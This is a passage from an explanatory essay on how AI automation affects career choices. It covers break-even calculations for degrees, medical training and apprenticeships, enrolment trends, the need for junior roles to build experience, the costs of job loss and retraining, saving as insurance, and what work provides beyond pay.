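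People may not have to choose between technical and social skills, because Deming found that the jobs that grew most required both. An electrician who can also run a crew and deal with an anxious client has more to fall back on than one who can only wire a building. A nurse who knows the patients and understands the ward's AI system well enough to know when to overrule it has an advantage over a colleague who knows only one or the other.

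## Is long or specialised training still worth it?

Nurses and electricians train for years before they earn full pay, and surgeons train for much longer. Whether the training is worth it depends on how long the higher pay lasts.

Suppose a student can train for n₁ years and then earn w₁ a year, or train for n₂ years and then earn w₂, where n₂ and w₂ are the larger numbers. If human work keeps its value for T years from today, the short course brings in w₁(T − n₁) and the long one w₂(T − n₂). The long course pays more in total if

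T > (w₂n₂ − w₁n₁) / (w₂ − w₁).

In the earlier example, eight years of training led to work that paid 3 units a year, while two years of training led to work that paid 1.8. The break-even point is (24 − 3.6)/1.2 = 17 years from the start of training, when both choices have brought in 27 units. The student therefore only needs to judge whether human work is likely to keep its value for more than 17 years, and doesn't need to know when it will lose it.

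The formula also works if people can still earn a living after T but long training no longer raises their pay, because both students then earn the same. T is therefore the number of years until the pay advantage disappears, which could happen long before full automation.

### Tuition, interest and paid training

In this example, each extra unit of tuition for the long course delays the break-even point by 1/1.2 years, or ten months, so four extra units would move it from 17 years to just over 20. Pay during training brings it forward. A trainee who earns 1 unit a year in the last four of the eight years breaks even in less than 14 years.

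Discounting also favours short training, because the pay from long training comes later. If the student discounts future income by 3 percent a year, the break-even point moves to about 20 years, and at 5 percent to about 23. At 9 percent, long training never breaks even, even if human work keeps its value forever. Long training is therefore less attractive to a student who has to borrow at a high rate.

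### Degrees, medicine and apprenticeships

A four-year American degree cost an average of $180,000 in 2024, according to the university association AAU's summary of New York Fed research. Only $30,000 of that was direct costs, after grants and scholarships. The other $150,000 was lost wages, at $37,500 a year. *Is College Still Worth It?* (Abel and Deitz, 2025) estimates that the typical graduate gets a return of 12.5 percent a year on this investment.

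A graduate who earned a steady $27,000 a year more than someone without a degree, for 40 years, would get about that return. The graduate would need 6.7 years of work to recover $180,000, so the degree would break even nearly 11 years after enrolment. In practice, the pay gap usually starts smaller and grows, so the degree would break even later. If the pay advantage disappeared 15 years after enrolment, the return would fall to about 7 percent. If it disappeared ten years after enrolment, the graduate would be $18,000 worse off than without the degree.

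Many graduates do worse than this. The return is 2.6 percent for someone at the 25th percentile of graduate earnings, according to Liberty Street Economics' *When College Might Not Be Worth It* (2025). For a typical graduate, the return falls to about 10 percent without financial aid, and to 7 percent if the degree takes six years. These figures leave out students who never finish.

The table compares several kinds of training. The two rows on degrees use the New York Fed's costs, and the others use round, illustrative figures:

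- A medical student pays $60,000 a year for four years, earns $70,000 a year during four years of hospital training, and then earns $250,000.
- A doctoral student pays no fees, gets $35,000 a year for six years, and then earns $90,000.
- An apprentice earns an average of $35,000 for four years and then $60,000.

People who train in medicine or take a doctorate would otherwise have a graduate job at $65,000, while those who take a degree or an apprenticeship would otherwise have a job at $37,500.

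| Training | Years | Shortfall when training ends | Extra pay a year afterwards | Break-even, from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree, typical graduate | 4 | $180,000 | $27,000 | 10.7 years |
| Bachelor's degree, 25th percentile | 4 | $180,000 | Under $10,000 | Over 22 years |
| Medicine, after a first degree | 8 | $480,000 | $185,000 | 10.6 years |
| Doctorate, after a first degree | 6 | $180,000 | $25,000 | 13.2 years |
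| Apprenticeship | 4 | $10,000 | $22,500 | 4.4 years |

Medical training breaks even about as soon as a typical bachelor's degree, even though the training takes twice as long, because doctors earn so much once they qualify. But someone whose medical career ended just as it began would be $480,000 behind, almost three times as far behind as a new bachelor's graduate. How soon a doctorate breaks even depends heavily on the field. If it raised pay by only $5,000 a year, it would take 42 years.

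The apprentice is in the safest position, because an employer pays for most of the training. After four years, a college student is $170,000 behind the apprentice. If the graduate then earns $20,000 a year more than the electrician, they catch up 12.5 years after enrolling, or 38 years after enrolling if the difference is $5,000 a year.

### The case for caution and the case for training anyway

Someone who starts medical school in 2027 will finish hospital training in 2035 and break even in about 2037. An 18-year-old who needs a first degree beforehand will break even in about 2041. Most of the median forecasts for full automation are later than that, but AI could lower doctors' pay well before it can do every job. In his essay for 80,000 Hours, Todd urges caution about such programmes but does not object to one or two years of training.

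The same essay gives four reasons why a long programme could still be worthwhile: real expertise may become more valuable, students can sometimes do useful work while they study, AI may progress slowly, and some people have no better option. The second reason is stronger for a doctorate than for most degrees, because doctoral students do research as part of their training. Many can also leave early with a master's degree, whereas someone who drops out of medical school can't practise medicine.

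Licences are another reason. The break-even formula assumes that all work loses its value at the same time, but the law may protect a doctor for longer than an office worker. Let T₁ be how long the short-trained job lasts and T₂ how long the long-trained one does. Long training then pays more if

T₂ > n₂ + w₁(T₁ − n₁)/w₂.

If the short-trained job in the original example lasts only ten years, the licensed profession has to last 12.8 years instead of 17. But the same reasoning can count against long training. If the short-trained job is a trade that lasts 30 years, the profession has to last nearly 25 years.

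Skipping a degree because of AI is expensive if change turns out to be slow. Over a 40-year working life, a graduate who earns $27,000 a year more than someone without a degree ends up $900,000 ahead after subtracting the cost of the degree. People can enrol later if AI progresses more slowly than they feared, but they will have fewer years left to earn the higher pay.

Students who have already started should compare only the remaining cost with the remaining benefit. A typical student with one year left has to spend about $45,000 more to get the full benefit of $27,000 a year, and will recover that spending in less than two years of work. 80,000 Hours thinks most people should finish college for similar reasons, or finish faster if they can. It usually advises against dropping out without an offer of paid work.

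### How students have responded

Americans are still going to college, but they are choosing different subjects. According to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), total enrolment in autumn 2026 was only 0.2 percent higher than a year earlier, but enrolment by subject changed much more.

| Change in enrolment, autumn 2025 to autumn 2026 | Computing | Health |
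|---|---|---|
| Four-year undergraduate | −12.4% | +6.2% |
| Two-year undergraduate | −12.3% | +4.3% |
| Graduate | −10.4% | +2.0% |

Students also seem to prefer shorter courses. The number of master's students fell by 3.7 percent. Spring enrolment in undergraduate certificates, which usually take less time than a degree, rose 10.2 percent from the year before, according to the centre's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026).

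AI is probably one reason for the change in subjects. *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs ranked more than 180 majors by how vulnerable their graduates' jobs were to AI. Goldman Sachs found the first statistically significant shift away from the most vulnerable majors in the 2025–26 academic year. Computer science was among the most vulnerable, although mathematics and computing had been among the majors with the highest returns in the New York Fed's figures. Those figures use graduates' 2023 earnings, so they can't show what students who enrol now will earn.

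Surveys suggest far more students worry about AI than act on it. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports that 16 percent of American students surveyed in October 2025 said they had changed their major because of AI, while 42 percent of bachelor's students and 56 percent of associate degree students had thought at least a fair amount about changing. The respondents came from an opt-in online panel, so they may not be typical. Times Higher Education's *Most employers have no plans to replace graduate roles with AI* reports a British survey of 710 people in which 13 percent of students had changed their career plans because of AI, up from 10 percent a year earlier.

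*A Growing Number of College Students Are Switching Majors* (Shibu, 2026) reports that students who switched most often moved to the social sciences (26 percent), business (17 percent) and technology (13 percent), so not all of them are choosing the subjects that look safest. Some students add AI to another subject instead. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) describes a psychology student at Virginia Commonwealth University who is minoring in AI because she wants to study behaviour at work. If AI turns out to matter less than she expects, she will still have a psychology degree.

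### Retraining for hands-on work

Some young workers are moving into teaching and the trades. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) describes a marketing student who became a primary-school teacher after seeing ChatGPT write the emails and do the consumer research he had done as an intern. The number of registered apprentices aged 24 and under rose by 20 percent between 2022 and 2024. Most of the recent progress in AI came after that, so other causes must have contributed.

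In an August survey (SurveyMonkey, 2026), one in five workers said they were considering a trade or manual job because of AI. But most of them only thought about it sometimes, and just 3 percent of all workers were switching.

Changing course can waste earlier training. AFP's *Job Forever* (2026) quotes a New Yorker who spent three years at a private college before training as an electrician and says he has learned more in three weeks at trade school. He left college partly because he was homesick, not because of AI. Three years of college cost about $135,000, including lost wages, based on the New York Fed's average.

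For someone with a good job, the main cost of retraining is usually lost pay. Suppose an office worker earning $60,000 a year starts a four-year apprenticeship that pays $35,000 a year and leads to a job at $60,000. The switch costs $100,000 in lost pay. If AI ends the office job in ten years, the worker earns the same total by switching now or waiting until then, because either way they spend four years on apprentice pay and the rest on $60,000. If the office job survives, the worker who waited saves $100,000.

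Fear of eventually losing a job isn't enough to justify leaving it now. Switching to a trade early makes sense if the worker would enjoy it more, would find an apprenticeship too hard at 50, or expects heavy competition for apprenticeships later.

### What happens when everyone chooses the same safe field?

Pay in a field can fall because too many people followed the same good advice to enter it. In the 1970s the economist Richard Freeman used a cobweb model to explain recurring gluts and shortages of engineers. Many students choose engineering when salaries are high, then graduate together about four years later. The glut lowers salaries, so fewer students enrol, which causes the next shortage.

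Suppose a trade would settle at 10,000 new workers a year and starting pay of $60,000, but a shortage has raised pay to $70,000. Each extra $1,000 of pay attracts 400 more trainees, and every 1,000 extra qualified workers lower pay by $2,000. Training takes four years.

| Year | Newly qualified workers | Starting pay | People who start training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | $70,000 | 14,000 |
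| 4 | 14,000 | $52,000 | 6,800 |
| 8 | 6,800 | $66,400 | 12,560 |
| 12 | 12,560 | $54,880 | 7,952 |

People who start training in year 0 expect $70,000 and get $52,000, while those who start in year 4, when the trade looks like a mistake, get $66,400. Each swing in pay here is 80 percent as large as the last. The swings would grow if trainees responded more strongly to pay, or pay to the number of trainees, and they would be smaller if students anticipated the glut.

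Computing has had this kind of boom. At the University of Tennessee, the number of computer science undergraduates rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 a year later, according to MarketWatch (2026). In the cobweb model, students who enrol now would face fewer competitors when they graduate. But the model assumes employers' demand stays the same. If AI permanently reduces the need for beginner programmers, salaries may not recover even when few people graduate.

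The trades don't look crowded yet. ACTE's *New Report Finds Nationwide Shortage of Workers in Skilled Trades* describes an analysis that found three job openings for every person who completes a training programme, and an annual shortage of 1.3 million workers. ACTE represents careers educators, who have an interest in promoting such training. The ratio may also exaggerate the shortage, since people can enter some of these jobs without completing a programme. The ratio could also change within one career. If the number of people completing training grew by 20 percent every two years, as the number of young apprentices recently did, three times as many people would be completing it in about 12 years.

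Crowding is less of a danger in fields that take a long time to learn, as Todd's fourth test implies. Someone choosing a field should check not only today's vacancies but also how many people are already training for it, whether places are limited, and what people who qualified last year are earning.

### How can beginners gain experience?

Training continues after qualification. A new lawyer learns by drafting routine contracts, and a new analyst by building simple financial models. These are the tasks AI does best, and the payroll records suggest that firms have been hiring fewer beginners in the jobs most exposed to it. Even if experienced people remain valuable, students need a way to gain that experience.

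Routine work used to pay for much of this training. Suppose a junior earns $50,000 a year during three years of training, produces routine work worth $55,000 a year, and takes up $15,000 a year of senior colleagues' time. The firm loses $10,000 a year, or $30,000 in total. If the trained junior is then worth $20,000 a year more than the firm pays, it recovers the loss in 18 months. If AI can do the same routine work for $5,000 a year, the junior's routine work is worth only that much to the firm. The firm then loses $60,000 a year, or $180,000 in total, and needs nine years to recover it. Few firms would take that risk, because a competitor could hire the junior as soon as the training ended.

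Each firm may then prefer to hire people trained elsewhere, even though all firms will need experienced staff later. Some may still train their own staff; 80,000 Hours suggests that consultancies may keep hiring juniors because they need future seniors. Most employers in the British survey had no plans to replace graduate roles with AI, though the survey covered only 30 employers.

If firms won't pay for the training, beginners may have to, by accepting lower wages or spending longer in education. This makes a degree less attractive. If a typical graduate had to work unpaid for two years before earning a graduate salary, the degree would break even after 15.4 years instead of 10.7. If those two years paid as much as a job that doesn't require a degree, it would break even after 12.7 years. Apprentices and hospital trainees already do something similar, accepting less than a qualified worker's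 pay in return for supervised experience.

80,000 Hours advises graduates to look for ways to skip the routine stage. Small, growing organisations give new staff more varied work than large ones, and a side project can teach someone to manage a budget or a contractor. This advice is good for confident people who can risk experimenting, but less useful in fields such as structural engineering, where a beginner can't safely practise alone.

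Beginners also need somebody to correct them. In a survey of interns by the accounting firm KPMG (2026), 57 percent named direct coaching as the most valuable way they had learned. AI may be making coaching less common. SurveyMonkey found that 23 percent of workers who use AI had told a colleague to ask AI before coming to them, often to save time or make the colleague more self-sufficient.

Workers disagree about whether juniors should use AI. In the same survey, 35 percent wanted to prohibit it and 42 percent would allow it with clear guidelines. A ban would make juniors practise doing the work themselves, but leave them unprepared for jobs that require using AI and checking its work. A firm could instead have a junior accountant reconcile the accounts alone first, then compare the result with the AI's and explain every difference to a senior colleague. That takes longer than letting the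 AI do it, so a graduate comparing two job offers should ask which employer sets aside paid time for this practice.

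## How can people prepare for their work losing value?

Someone can choose a sensible occupation, train well and still lose the job to a machine at 45. The harm depends partly on things they can influence beforehand, such as their other skills, their savings and any other assets they own.

### How much do people lose with a job?

*The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (Athey, Simon and colleagues, 2023) compared Swedish workers whose workplaces closed with similar workers who were not displaced. Job loss cut annual earnings by 24 percent at first, and about a third of that loss remained ten years later. Someone earning $50,000 would initially lose $12,000 a year, and would still be losing about $4,000 a year after a decade.

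The losses seem larger when technology is shrinking the whole occupation. *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a Goldman Sachs study of more than 20,000 Americans. Over the ten years after losing a job in such an occupation, people's real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Many moved down into more routine work because the technology that eliminated their jobs had also made their skills less valuable.

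Losses vary enormously around these averages. *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) examines West German firms that closed between 2000 and 2005. Over five years, the most common loss was only about three months' pay, and roughly a quarter of workers came out ahead. A minority with catastrophic losses made the average outcome worse.

The Germans who recovered well changed occupation, industry or region immediately. Those who did badly changed about as often, but only after long unemployment and a series of unstable jobs. This doesn't prove that moving quickly causes recovery, since those who did may have had good offers. Hanushek and colleagues attribute much of the difference to luck and to circumstances not in the records.

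The kind of job people move to matters, as well as how quickly they move. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) cites a study in which people who moved to more demanding jobs caught up within seven years, while those who moved to less demanding ones never did.

### Who is in a good position to adapt?

Manning and Aguirre scored 356 American occupations on four things that help people recover from losing a job: savings they can get at quickly, skills that other (preferably growing) occupations use, a dense local job market, and youth. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median scores. Another 6.1 million are in occupations that score in the bottom quarter, and most of them do clerical work. Financial analysts and secretaries are both highly exposed, but analysts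 score near the top and secretaries near the bottom.

The scores describe whole occupations, so a secretary with a year's savings may be better prepared than an analyst in debt. People can't change their age, but they can save money and learn a second skill while they still have a job.

Savings mainly give people more time to find work. In one study that Manning and Aguirre cite, severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search for longer but didn't lead to noticeably better wages. The evidence is better that such payments help people find secure jobs, especially people with little money of their own. A household that spends $3,000 a month and would receive $1,200 a month in benefits needs $10,800 in savings to get through six months without work.

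How well people recover from losing a job varies with age, education and location. Americans aged 55 to 64 who lost a job were 16 percentage points less likely to find another than those aged 35 to 44. In the Goldman study, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as other workers displaced by technology. Swedes in thinly populated areas lost more than those in cities, yet Athey and colleagues found that displaced workers rarely moved to where the jobs were.

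All this evidence comes from periods when most other employers still needed people. If AI displaced millions of clerks at once, they could crowd the fields that were still hiring. A skill used in twenty occupations is good protection if one of them declines, but no protection if AI learns the skill itself.

### Does retraining raise people's pay?

America's main public programme for jobseekers rarely moves them into a different field. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) analysed 23 million records and found that 45 percent of participants returned to their old industry and 27 percent to the same occupation. But only about 5 percent received any training, so these figures reflect help with job searches more than retraining. Apprenticeships had the best results, though they made up 2 percent of the training in 2023–24.

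The results look better for people who did train. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared them with similar people who got only job-search help from the same programme. Among people from occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised quarterly earnings by about $1,000 before 2020 and $3,000 by 2022–24. Most of the gain came from moving into less exposed work.

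Suppose a course costs $5,000 and keeps someone out of a $35,000-a-year job for six months. The total cost, including lost pay, is $22,500. If the course raised their earnings by $3,000 a quarter, they would recover that in just under two years. If it raised them by $1,000 a quarter, recovering it would take more than five and a half years. Someone who is already unemployed gives up less pay, so they would recover the cost sooner.

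People who trained for jobs that use AI heavily had returns 29 percent lower than people from AI-exposed jobs who chose more general training, according to the paper's 2025 abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025). The abstract also attributes the gains from training to the years when employers were shortest of workers. The gains may therefore be smaller in 2026, when American firms are hiring little, and smaller still if AI ever displaces many people at once.

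Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from randomised trials, whose results aren't skewed by motivated people being more likely to sign up. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviews programmes that train low-wage workers for a particular industry. These raised earnings by 12 to 34 percent, largely by getting people into better-paid industries and occupations. The programmes screen applicants, so the people they turn away might have gained less. MDRC's *Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years* cautions that not every programme of this kind works.

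Choosing a good course is hard. Jacobs and Canedy note that Americans with a public training voucher can choose from more than 75,000 programmes but have no comparable figures on how well each performs.

### Why don't worried workers retrain?

In 2022 Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh surveyed 4,284 American workers, who on average saw a 35 percent chance of losing their job to automation within ten years. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2023), they found that the most worried were also the most likely to say they would retrain. To test whether worry was the cause, they told a random half of the sample what risk other people saw in the same occupation. Workers who learned that the risk was higher than they had thought became no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation, but they did become more interested in joining a union.

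The survey predates ChatGPT and measured people's intentions, not what they went on to do. Rauh's explanation still seems plausible. In an interview with Yeranossian (2026) in *The Economics of Transparency in Talent Markets*, he calls retraining "a jump into the void", because people pay for a course without knowing whether a job will follow. They may also have to compete with younger applicants whose skills are newer. He thinks more people would retrain if somebody guaranteed them a job at the end. An apprenticeship comes close to that, since the apprentice already has an employer.

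*How Do Workers Perceive the Risks from Automation* reports that the American truck drivers most worried about automation were also the most likely to plan to invest further in truck driving. This was not true of drivers who knew how cheap community college was. Telling the others about the low cost might not be enough to change their plans, because drivers who expect many colleagues to leave may also expect higher pay for those who stay.

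### Saving and owning capital

If automation shifts income from workers to owners, people who own some of the machines, companies or land would get back part of what they lose in wages. There are good arguments for and against preparing this way, none of which is financial advice.

A young worker's most valuable asset is usually their future pay. Someone who expects to earn $50,000 a year for 30 years has future earnings worth about $980,000 today, discounted at 3 percent a year. If the work keeps its value for only ten years, those earnings are worth about $427,000. Workers can't sell half of their future work and buy something else, the way a building's owner could sell half the building. Most people therefore have nearly all their wealth in a single asset.

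People can choose investments that should do well if human work loses its value. Suppose a worker has $100,000 in savings and will earn another $800,000 if human work keeps its value, but only $200,000 if it doesn't. In a steady investment, the savings grow to $125,000 in either case. In an automation investment, they shrink to $50,000 if human work keeps its value and grow to $200,000 if it doesn't.

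| | Work keeps its value | Work loses its value |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings plus steady investment | $925,000 | $325,000 |
| Earnings plus automation investment | $850,000 | $400,000 |

If the two futures are equally likely, both investments give an average total of $625,000. The automation investment is riskier by itself but makes the worker's overall finances safer. By the same reasoning, shares in one's own employer are usually a poor choice, because a worker could lose the job and the savings together.

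It is hard to know which investments would behave this way. In Restrepo's model, income goes to the owners of compute, while Barnett expects land to gain most in the long run. AI companies might compete so hard that their customers get most of the benefit, or the most profitable one might not sell shares to the public. A fund that owns a little of everything is more likely to include the winners, but it also includes the companies they ruin.

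Another objection is that share prices may already reflect what investors expect from AI. If investors think a share is equally likely to end up worth $180 or $20, it might cost $100 today, and the buyer would gain nothing on average. That is a problem for someone who hopes to get rich from a forecast, but less so for someone who wants insurance, because the share still pays out when wages fall. If many workers want the same protection, the price may rise above $100, and the extra is in effect an insurance premium.

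Such shares could also fall just when people need the money. Firms cut routine jobs most heavily in recessions, according to the Goldman study, and share prices often fall then too. Money for the next job search is therefore safer in a bank account.

The most serious objection is that few people could save enough. Replacing a $30,000 wage takes $750,000 invested at a 4 percent return. Someone who saves $5,000 a year for 20 years at a 5 percent return will have about $165,000. At 4 percent, that would provide $6,600 a year, which would help but wouldn't be enough to live on.

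If wages fell a long way, most people's incomes would depend more on politics than on their investments. Korinek and Juelfs conclude that avoiding mass misery would require either widespread ownership of capital or government benefits. Workers seem to recognize this. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, those who learned that their risk was at least 50 points higher than they had thought wanted average income tax to be 4 points higher and universal basic income to be larger. People with money to spare can start saving now, though, without needing other voters to agree.

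### What if workers can no longer save?

Saving is hardest for people whose work has already lost value. Goldman found that people displaced by technology between the ages of 25 and 35 built up less wealth, largely because they bought homes later. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues add in *Robotization and occupational mobility* (2026) that people invest less in housing and pursue less education when their expected lifetime earnings fall.

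Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, model the same problem for a whole economy. Automation needs investment, and some of the money comes from workers' savings. As machines replace workers, those savings dry up. Automation can pay for itself only once

s₁C + s₂M ≥ I,

where C is the income from ordinary capital, M is the income from machines that do workers' tasks, s₁ and s₂ are the shares of each that their owners save, and I is the investment that further automation needs. Edhan and Hellman call this point "breakaway".

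Suppose workers earn $60 of every $100 and save 10 percent of it, while owners earn $40 and save 30 percent. Workers then save $6 and owners $12. If automation costs $16, workers' savings must cover $4 of it. If wages later fall to $30, workers save $3 and owners save $21. Owners could then finance $20 of automation alone, but the combined savings of $24 would not cover automation that costs $26. Very rapid automation could therefore stall because it impoverishes the workers who help finance it.

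This might not protect workers for long. In the model, investors who plan ahead start to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful. Total wages can also shrink while average pay in the remaining jobs rises, so people who keep their jobs might still be able to save. The model assumes people save a fixed share of each kind of income, and it doesn't predict when breakaway would happen. Still, individuals have a reason not to put off saving, because they can buy a share of the machines out of their wages only while they have wages.

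### What else does work provide?

Money would not replace everything people get from a job. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose flax mill had closed. By 1932, three-quarters of its families had nobody in work. According to *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (Susskind, 2023), the researchers found that the villagers had far more free time than before but borrowed fewer library books, dropped out of political parties and stopped going to cultural events, and that the men walked more slowly in the street.

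The villagers were also poor, which could explain some of their apathy. But later studies have found that unemployment substantially reduces well-being even after allowing for lost income. A job also gives people a fixed time to get up, contact with others, a position in society and somebody who notices when they don't turn up.

Not everyone finds meaning in a job. When researchers asked adults in 17 rich countries what gave their lives meaning, only a quarter mentioned their work. In Britain, almost 40 percent of people think their work makes no meaningful contribution to the world. Someone who loses such a job may mainly miss the pay and the company of coworkers.

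Susskind also doubts that we can learn much from studies of today's unemployed about a world where most people don't work. An unemployed person today has neighbours who work and who may wonder what is wrong with someone who doesn't. That stigma could fade if hardly anyone had a job. Attitudes to work have changed before. Ancient Thebes barred people from public office if they had engaged in trade within the past ten years.

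Retirement is perhaps a better comparison. Retired people also lose their colleagues and their routine, but they usually know the date in advance and nobody thinks less of them for stopping. If a lack of work does most harm when it is unexpected and shameful, a society that gradually shortened working lives might avoid much of what happened in Marienthal. Retired people still have to find something to do, which may be hard for those who had no life outside work.

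Korinek and Juelfs suggest that people could continue to work for the structure and purpose even if they no longer needed the pay, and that society might eventually find better ways to provide both. Some alternatives already exist, but they provide different things. A weekly language class gives people a timetable and some company, while coaching a children's football team or driving an elderly neighbour to hospital also makes them needed. In Marienthal, the unemployed villagers didn't take up such activities just because they had the time, which suggests starting them while still employed.
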